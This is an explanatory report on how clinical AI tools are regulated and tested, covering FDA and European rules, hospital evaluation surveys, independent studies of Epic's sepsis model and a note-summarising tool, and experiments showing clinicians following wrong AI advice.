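FDA is still working out how to test generative AI. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess devices that use it, before and after they go on sale. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the main difficulty: users can ask a chatbot almost anything and may get different answers to similar questions, so nobody can test every possible input. FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on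 the training of clinicians. The developer would first test the device's medical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic. It would then confirm that the device works in real or realistic conditions, which might involve anything from old patient data to a randomised trial. FDA has not committed to these early ideas.

Models that hospitals build themselves often have no outside check. Clearance is permission to market a device, and a hospital that builds a model for its own wards isn't marketing it. The people who built the model may also decide whether it is good enough. They can, however, test it on the hospital's own patients more easily than a vendor could.

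### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally also needs a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body, which examines the maker's clinical evidence. EU device law has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. A risk score that is exempt from FDA review may therefore still need a notified body's certificate before a European hospital can buy it.

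It is hard to tell how thorough these checks are in practice. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark, so researchers can't easily repeat the American counts there. More information is public about problems found after devices reach the market, because makers must issue safety notices when they correct a device already on sale. Ren and colleagues searched the notices that regulators had published in 18 European countries and found 179 about AI devices on the FDA's list.

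The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including much medical software. These duties cover areas such as record-keeping, human oversight and the quality of training data. But the EU has delayed them, so a European doctor who assumes that the Act guarantees the quality of her hospital's software is relying on checks that makers don't yet have to pass.

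The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. British device rules grew out of older EU directives, which let makers classify much software as low-risk and certify it themselves. Great Britain also accepts CE marks for many devices, so a British hospital may be relying on a check that a notified body did for the EU market.

### What American hospitals check themselves

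Since regulators leave so much out, a hospital's own tests matter a great deal. The best national figures come from a federal brief based on the American Hospital Association's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in the electronic record. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after putting them into use.

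These figures are encouraging, but others from the same survey are much lower. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that, in the 2023 data, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The breakdown by Chang and colleagues shows that the two sets of figures differ mostly because of how many models a hospital had to evaluate to be counted.

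| Hospitals using predictive AI | Checked all or most models | Checked some or few | Checked any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| After implementation, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

Over a year, the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, which is real progress. The rise from 61% to 82% is not evidence of a larger improvement, because Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that checked most or all of their models.

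The stricter measure is also more useful to a doctor. If her hospital has tested two of its ten models, it counts among the 82%, but the score on her screen probably comes from one of the other eight. Even a hospital that has tested most of its models may not have tested the one she uses. The survey counts billing and scheduling models, which spread quickly between 2023 and 2024, along with models that predict sepsis.

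Small differences remain, possibly because the researchers handled incomplete answers differently. For 2024, Chang and colleagues reported 71% for accuracy and 58% for monitoring, while Everson and colleagues reported 65.6% and 53.3%. Both of the latter figures are about 8% lower in relative terms. This would happen if about 8% of hospitals skipped these questions and Everson and colleagues counted them as not having checked, while Chang and colleagues left them out. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both pairs of figures.

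In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether they had evaluated their models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether they had evaluated them for bias, and 18% did not know whether they had checked them after implementation. Chang and colleagues appear to have included these hospitals in the total. If so, only about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and leaving out the "don't know" answers would raise the share that had tested at least some from 82% to about 96%.

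Hospitals whose respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested their AI models should be counted when asking whether clinicians can trust these tools. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, a ward doctor is unlikely to know either. Some of these hospitals may have tested their models thoroughly in a department that the respondent never hears from, but they would then struggle to tell their doctors what they found.

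Only 3% of hospitals said that none of the people or committees listed in the survey was accountable for evaluating models, and 74% named more than one. Several groups can catch more errors than one, and Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to the layers of checking that banks use for their financial models. But each group can also assume that another has done the work. The survey can't show which happens more often.

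Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, only 41% of independent hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in a multi-hospital system. The gap between large and small hospitals was far smaller (74% and 65%). This suggests that belonging to a system matters more than size, perhaps because one team can test a model for all the system's hospitals. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all (37% compared with 86%), which limits how many patients the gap affects.

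But part of the apparent advantage of belonging to a system may not be real, because the survey asked about evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could answer yes if its system had tested a sepsis score only at a big city hospital, where patients may be sicker and staff may record vital signs more often. That test would be useful, but it would not count as local validation for the rural hospital.

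The figures probably make hospitals look better than they should for other reasons too. Hospitals reported their own testing, and nobody inspected the tests. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences such as size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for everything, and hospitals that are proud of their AI governance may have been keener to answer. The brief covers only predictive AI, so it doesn't show whether hospitals tested their scribes and chatbots.

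The accuracy question did not cover when the hospital tested its models or what it found. A hospital would count as having evaluated a sepsis score even if it tested the score two years after installing it, found that it missed most cases, and left it switched on.

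## What did independent tests find in tools that were already widely used?

Independent researchers have tested some clinical AI tools years after hospitals adopted them. Some performed much worse than their makers had reported and others did about as well as promised, but a doctor could not have identified the better tools from the number of hospitals using them.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

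An early example is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first system in the late 1990s. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, later paid clinics extra for using the software, and radiologists came to use it on most American mammograms.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared mammograms that radiologists had read with and without computer-aided detection software, and found that the software did not improve accuracy. This wasn't a randomised trial, so clinics with the software may have differed from those without it. But radiologists who had worked both with and without the software were no more accurate when they used it.

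Such software could do well in early tests and still help very little. Suppose it marks 90% of cancers but also puts an average of two false marks on every mammogram. In a test on 100 stored images of cancer, it would mark 90. In a clinic that screens 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, radiologists would see four or five correct marks among about 2,000 false ones. They might well start to dismiss the marks, including the correct ones.

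The extra payment also gave clinics a reason to use the software whether or not it found more cancers, so its widespread use was weak evidence that it did. There is better evidence for newer mammography software, at least for the product tested in the MASAI trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers have examined the sepsis model in Epic's electronic health record more thoroughly than almost any other risk score. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was released in 2018 and gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short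 among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

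Michigan Medicine's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The published counts give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight flags were false alarms.

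The absence of a flag meant very little, because about 5.4% of unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. Although 95% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, that figure would have been 93% if the software had never flagged anyone.

Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients the model caught. They were slow to treat the other 183, which is one patient for every 38 flags.

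### Epic's reply

Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's more favourable interpretation, which is that the model would "likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". This is a reasonable point. If earlier treatment had saved one in 20 of them, the model would have prevented about nine deaths in less than a year. A hospital with enough staff to examine 38 flagged patients for each one who benefits from earlier attention might think that worthwhile.

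Epic's main objection was that the researchers had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. It recommended a higher threshold for ward doctors and nurses, to reduce false alarms. But the model can't catch more patients at a higher threshold, and it had already missed two-thirds of them at the low one. The most worrying result was the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

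Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But the first version used a fixed formula, so the threshold was the main thing a hospital could tune.

The company also rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy on an Epic website. This helps hospitals that look up the information, but it doesn't let outsiders check the figures. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called for external validation of such models before they spread, and asked health systems to employ data scientists who could do it.

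### What counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's comes from a disagreement about what the model should predict. No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it using patients' records. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. He accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, but thought that definition was clinically unhelpful.

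The timing matters because the model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Kamran and colleagues that tested how much this contributed to the model's measured performance. The first version's AUROC was 0.62 when all scores were included, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment began were included.

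Dutta and colleagues also cite a more favorable study by Cull and colleagues, who defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. After their hospital introduced an alert that used the model, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. This is encouraging, but the hospital may have improved its sepsis care in other ways at the same time, or started to diagnose milder cases. For example, suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year. The next year the numbers are the same, except that the hospital also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert prevented no deaths.

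The model's accuracy depended on the hospital as well as the definition. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters, in which the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and at best 0.72 in the others. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs for reasons other than sepsis, which probably makes sepsis harder to detect.

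### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. It addressed some of the criticisms, and hospitals can now retrain it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all retrained it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

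| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The second version was a large improvement on the first. When Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, the second did better at every system and every threshold. It kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic's own tests of the second version had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's claims were about right.

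The first version also scored better in this study than it did in 2021. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in some places it was as good as Epic had originally said, at least under the study's definition of sepsis.

Most of the second version's flags are still false alarms. Even at Oregon, where the tool had its highest positive predictive value, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The tool had a better AUROC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a lower positive predictive value because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

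Copying another hospital's settings is risky. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed many more patients, and staff couldn't have known this from looking at the screen.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it gives useful warning in about 42% of all cases. The exclusion may not matter much clinically, since doctors had usually begun to suspect infection in these patients, but a hospital should not expect useful warning in 60% of its sepsis cases.

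Another difficulty is that the model was already in use, so its alerts may have helped make its predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the systems switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small. However, all four had used alerts from the first version, so their earlier rates could also have been affected. The researchers did not test whether the new version saved lives.

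As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some may have had good reason to keep it, since Epic recommends retraining the new version on at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues, which could be difficult for a small hospital. But the first version's continued use four years after the Michigan study was weak evidence of its quality, because Epic already offered a more accurate version.

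### How the same score can look good or bad

The second version's measured accuracy also depends on which patients researchers include, how they define sepsis and how they count. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of it at the nine hospitals of a health system in the northeastern United States, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. They compared the scores for 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

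| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health tracking | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and scores were identical, but there were almost two and a half times as many cases under one definition of sepsis as under another. AUROC was highest with SEP-1 and positive predictive value was highest with Sepsis-3, so a vendor and a critic could each cite an accurate figure that supported their case.

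The overall AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 also overstates how well the tool would perform for a ward doctor. About two-thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis is easy, and many such pairs raise the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75.

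Dutta and colleagues concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse when they considered only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures. But for scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though restricting the analysis this way can also change which patients it includes.

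How researchers count can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a patient's score sets off an alert every day from Monday to Thursday, and she develops sepsis shortly after the Thursday alert. Researchers who count patients would record one success, but those who count predictions would also record three false alarms, which is closer to the experience of the nurse who answered all four alerts.

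In their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The second version had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every correct one when they counted patients, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every correct one when they counted predictions.

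Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting patients rather than predictions makes the model look better than it is. For a patient who developed sepsis, they looked only at scores from the eight hours beforehand, so earlier false alarms weren't counted. Most patients without sepsis left within hours, so the model had little time to flag them wrongly. These are good arguments, but 0.62 may understate how well the model works at other hospitals, because this copy had not been retrained locally. Other researchers who counted predictions found smaller drops. For predicting sepsis a few hours ahead, the AUROC was 0.84 in Dutta's study and ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 across sites in the four health systems.

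The better method depends on how the hospital uses the score. A hospital that puts patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay after the first alert mostly needs to know how many patients will be flagged, while one that sends a nurse for every alert needs to know how many alerts there will be. In the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time during the stay.

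Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to save staff time, and the researchers at the four systems recommended this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that mattered. This setting could therefore make a fairly good model much less useful to a hospital.

### A hidden bias in predicting costs

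Researchers can also find that a model predicts its target well but that the target is a poor choice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

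Suppose a Black woman and a White man have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. His care will cost $10,000 next year and hers will cost $8,000, because she finds it harder to see a doctor. The software predicts both costs perfectly, and the health system offers help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. He gets the help and she doesn't, even though her difficulty seeing a doctor is a reason to offer it to her.

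A hospital could have tested this software on its own patients and missed the bias. If it had compared predicted costs with actual costs, the software would have passed for both groups. The bias appears only when someone compares the scores with how sick the patients are.

A similar problem could affect tests of sepsis models. Wong and colleagues checked the second version of Epic's model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the groups' different sepsis rates seemed to explain any they found. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, more of that group's sepsis patients would be counted as not having it. The check is therefore good evidence about the cases doctors treated, but it can't rule out bias in the cases they missed.

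### Tools that held up

Some of Epic's other models did about as well as the company claimed. Patel and colleagues found 22 independent studies of its tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the combined results with Epic's own. The sepsis figures are for the first version of the sepsis model.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Range across sites or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
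| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

The models for deterioration and for death in intensive care clearly held up, though only one study tested the model for death. Patel and colleagues seem harsh in counting the readmission model among those that fell short. At three general hospitals in North Carolina, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic had reported. Its average was lower partly because it included a study of 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, where the model scored 0.51. That result is a good reason not to use the model for those patients, but it doesn't show that Epic's figure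 was wrong for general patients.

The end-of-life index may also be better than its average suggests. Two of the three studies covered only people with cancer, many of whom were close to death and therefore hard to rank. In the third, which covered 215,731 older adults, the AUROC was 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

A tool can perform as well as its maker claims and still not be very useful. In one study of the deterioration model, a threshold that identified half of the patients who deteriorated had a positive predictive value of 6%. A higher threshold raised that value to 14% but identified only 24% of those patients. Whether either threshold is worth using depends on how much work each alert creates.

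### A generative tool in the patient record

Independent tests of generative tools already used in patients' records are newer and harder to interpret. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post, summarises a preprint about IP Insights, Epic's tool for summarising a patient's notes. Researchers at a seven-hospital health system examined 706 of its summaries. They used an automated detector to split the summaries into statements and look for hallucinations (statements the AI made up). In the 671 summaries not used to develop or check the detector, it flagged 11.8% of 40,452 statements.

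That is about seven flagged statements in an average summary. But the figure depends heavily on the detector, which the researchers had checked against doctors' judgement on only five summaries. It disagreed with the doctors on about 3% of the statements. If it were wrong equally often in the other summaries, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 9% or as high as about 15%. Five summaries are too few to be confident even of that range. The blog post also doesn't report how many of the errors could have harmed a patient, and an invented allergy matters much more than a wrong date for an old knee operation.

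The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. The blog calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair, since a long record contains many repetitive notes and a good summary might ignore most of them. Technical limits can also restrict which notes a tool uses. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic summariser in San Diego that could handle only a limited amount of text and worked from selected types of note. But a doctor who assumes the summary covers the whole record could easily overlook something important.

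The summaries were also inconsistent. When the researchers generated second summaries, only 38% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors caring for the same patient could therefore read different accounts of her history.

In a survey, 46% of the system's clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That is worrying if the detector is even roughly right, because the summaries would then contain several errors each. The blog instead takes the result as a sign of scepticism. According to the consultancy Galen Growth, Epic reports more than 16 million uses a month of its Art Insights summaries, though nobody has audited that number.

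Studies of similar tools have given mixed results. Doctors at NYU Langone used 100 admissions to test an Epic tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. Residents edited the AI drafts less than those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. epocrates (2026) describes another study of hospital summaries, which concluded that a more elaborate AI system could enter clinical care with "minimal safety risk". However, its safety results came from physicians' reports, so they would not include errors the physicians missed.

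Hallucination rates from different studies can be misleading when compared directly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reported hallucinations in 3.4% of 1,469 responses from a tool for African primary care clinics. In one, the tool interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". The 3.4% is a share of whole responses, while the 11.8% for Epic's tool is a share of individual statements. Each Epic summary contains about 60 statements, so nearly every summary would have at least one error if the errors were spread evenly.

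### Why there is no reliable failure rate

The published studies can't show what share of widely used AI tools fail independent tests, because researchers don't choose tools at random. They may test a tool because it is famous, because they already doubt it, or because their own hospital uses it. Many of the studies here also concern a single company, so they don't show how often other vendors' tools fail.

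Selective publication can make AI tools look better or worse than they are. Suppose hospitals run 90 tests of AI tools and 30 of them (33%) turn out badly. If hospitals publish half of the bad results, because these are more newsworthy, but only a tenth of the good ones, 71% of the published results will be bad. If they instead publish half of the good results and a tenth of the bad ones, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, only 9% will be bad. Patel and colleagues worry mainly about unpublished bad results, which would make Epic's tools look better than they are. But a hospital that finds its sepsis model works as expected may see little reason to write a paper about it.

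The hospitals that publish their results are also unusual. Two of the three studies behind the combined sepsis figure came from the University of Michigan, which treats many patients with complicated conditions. The sepsis model tended to do worse at such hospitals, so it may have done better at the ordinary community hospitals that never tested it. It may have done worse at some of them if they set it up carelessly.

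Hundreds of hospitals had the first version of the sepsis model before anyone published an independent test of it in 2021. The first published outside test of the second version, in a single emergency department, came in 2025, almost three years after its release. Some hospitals had probably tested each version privately, but a doctor looking for published independent evidence would have found none on the first version in 2020 or on the second in 2024. Trusting the model because so many hospitals used it would probably have been a mistake with the first version, and less of one with the second.

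## Can clinicians be expected to catch the errors themselves?

Clinicians catch some of an AI tool's errors, but in experiments they have often followed wrong advice, even after training in AI or long experience in their specialty. This is a problem because many people treat the clinician's review as the main protection against a bad output. Clinicians seem to do best when they can quickly compare the output with something they can see for themselves.

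### The circle of reliance

A doctor who acts on a risk score assumes that the regulator, the vendor or the hospital has tested it. But the regulator may have exempted the software on the grounds that a doctor can review its advice, and the vendor and hospital may be counting on her review too. Each party has a reason to check less because it believes another is checking.

Suppose a hospital's testing would remove 80% of a tool's errors and a doctor's careful review would catch 80% of the rest, so that 4% get through. If the hospital and the doctor are each less careful because they rely on the other, and each catches only half of the errors that reach them, 25% get through. That is more than the 20% that one careful check would miss on its own.

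A trial in Kenya shows how responsibility can end up with the clinician. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to read what a clinician enters in the patient's record and warn of possible mistakes. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope, and the clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients. The researchers monitored the tool closely, but a clinic that installed a similar tool without a trial might have only its clinicians' judgement to rely on.

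Hospital staff and patients also place a lot of trust in human review. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a small panel that included clinicians, patients, students and software developers. Participants identified human review of automated decisions as the most critical safeguard, with 84% supporting it.

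Doctors tend to accept the role of catching AI errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most said that physicians remained responsible for decisions. One said he would never simply adopt an AI's answer. But three trainees recalled a case in which an AI's output risked strongly influencing them, and there may have been other cases that nobody noticed.

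### Wrong advice from language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The most direct way to measure it is to give doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered trial of this kind in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written descriptions of patients) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three vignettes.

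The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported that physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the drop in those cases would be about 28 points.

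This is a large effect, but some of it may not be automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, and the other group on only three. Physicians with no advice might also have scored lower on the other three. The trial had no such group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing useful help. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped even though it clearly didn't make the physicians immune.

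A Spanish simulation dealt with the first problem. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only about half of them. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without having seen it.

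When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The AI's influence therefore accounts for at most about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Hard cases mislead both people and software, so counting every shared mistake as automation bias will exaggerate the bias.

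Overall, the physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Physicians working without it also could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic.

The way an AI presents its answer may also affect how often doctors accept a wrong one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

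When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 30%. With a ranked list of diagnoses, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives should remind doctors that the first might be wrong. They may instead assume from the list that the alternatives have already been thoroughly considered.

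The comparison puts the list at a slight disadvantage, though, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, but in only four or five with the other formats. Radiologists might have made the same mistakes in the extra cases without its help.

None of these three experiments put a real patient at risk. In practice, doctors may be more careful because someone could die, but they are also more likely to be tired, interrupted and short of time.

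### Wrong advice about images

An earlier experiment on mammograms had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

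| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences. It isn't clear which way these differences bias the result. Frequent errors should have made the radiologists warier, so an error that comes up once a month in practice might be even harder to catch.

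An AI tool can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the NHS breast screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. When reading alone, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when reading with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a doctor can inspect a false mark, but no mark draws her attention to a cancer the AI has missed.

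Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which clinicians diagnosed vignettes less accurately when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding standard explanations of the model's predictions, an obvious remedy, did not prevent the harm.

People follow bad advice from other people too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a supposed human expert. But an AI tool can give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

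### Why it can make sense to follow wrong advice

A conscientious doctor can have good reasons to follow an AI's wrong advice, so automation bias is not necessarily a sign of laziness. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a doctor answers it correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree 23 times on average, with the AI right in 19 of those cases and the doctor right in four. If she can't tell which four, her best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time. She will then be right in 95 cases instead of 80, but she will catch none of the AI's five errors.

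Her review helps only if she recognises at least some of those four cases. Sánchez suggests that whether she can depends on how easy the output is to check. When software marks a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor only has to look at the spot. Checking a diagnosis that a chatbot proposes in confident prose is much harder, because it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This would explain why AI has helped doctors more reliably in trials of image reading than in diagnosis from a patient's whole story. Sánchez presents the idea as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested. If it is right, doctors will be poor at reviewing sepsis scores, because a wrong score looks as plausible as a right one.

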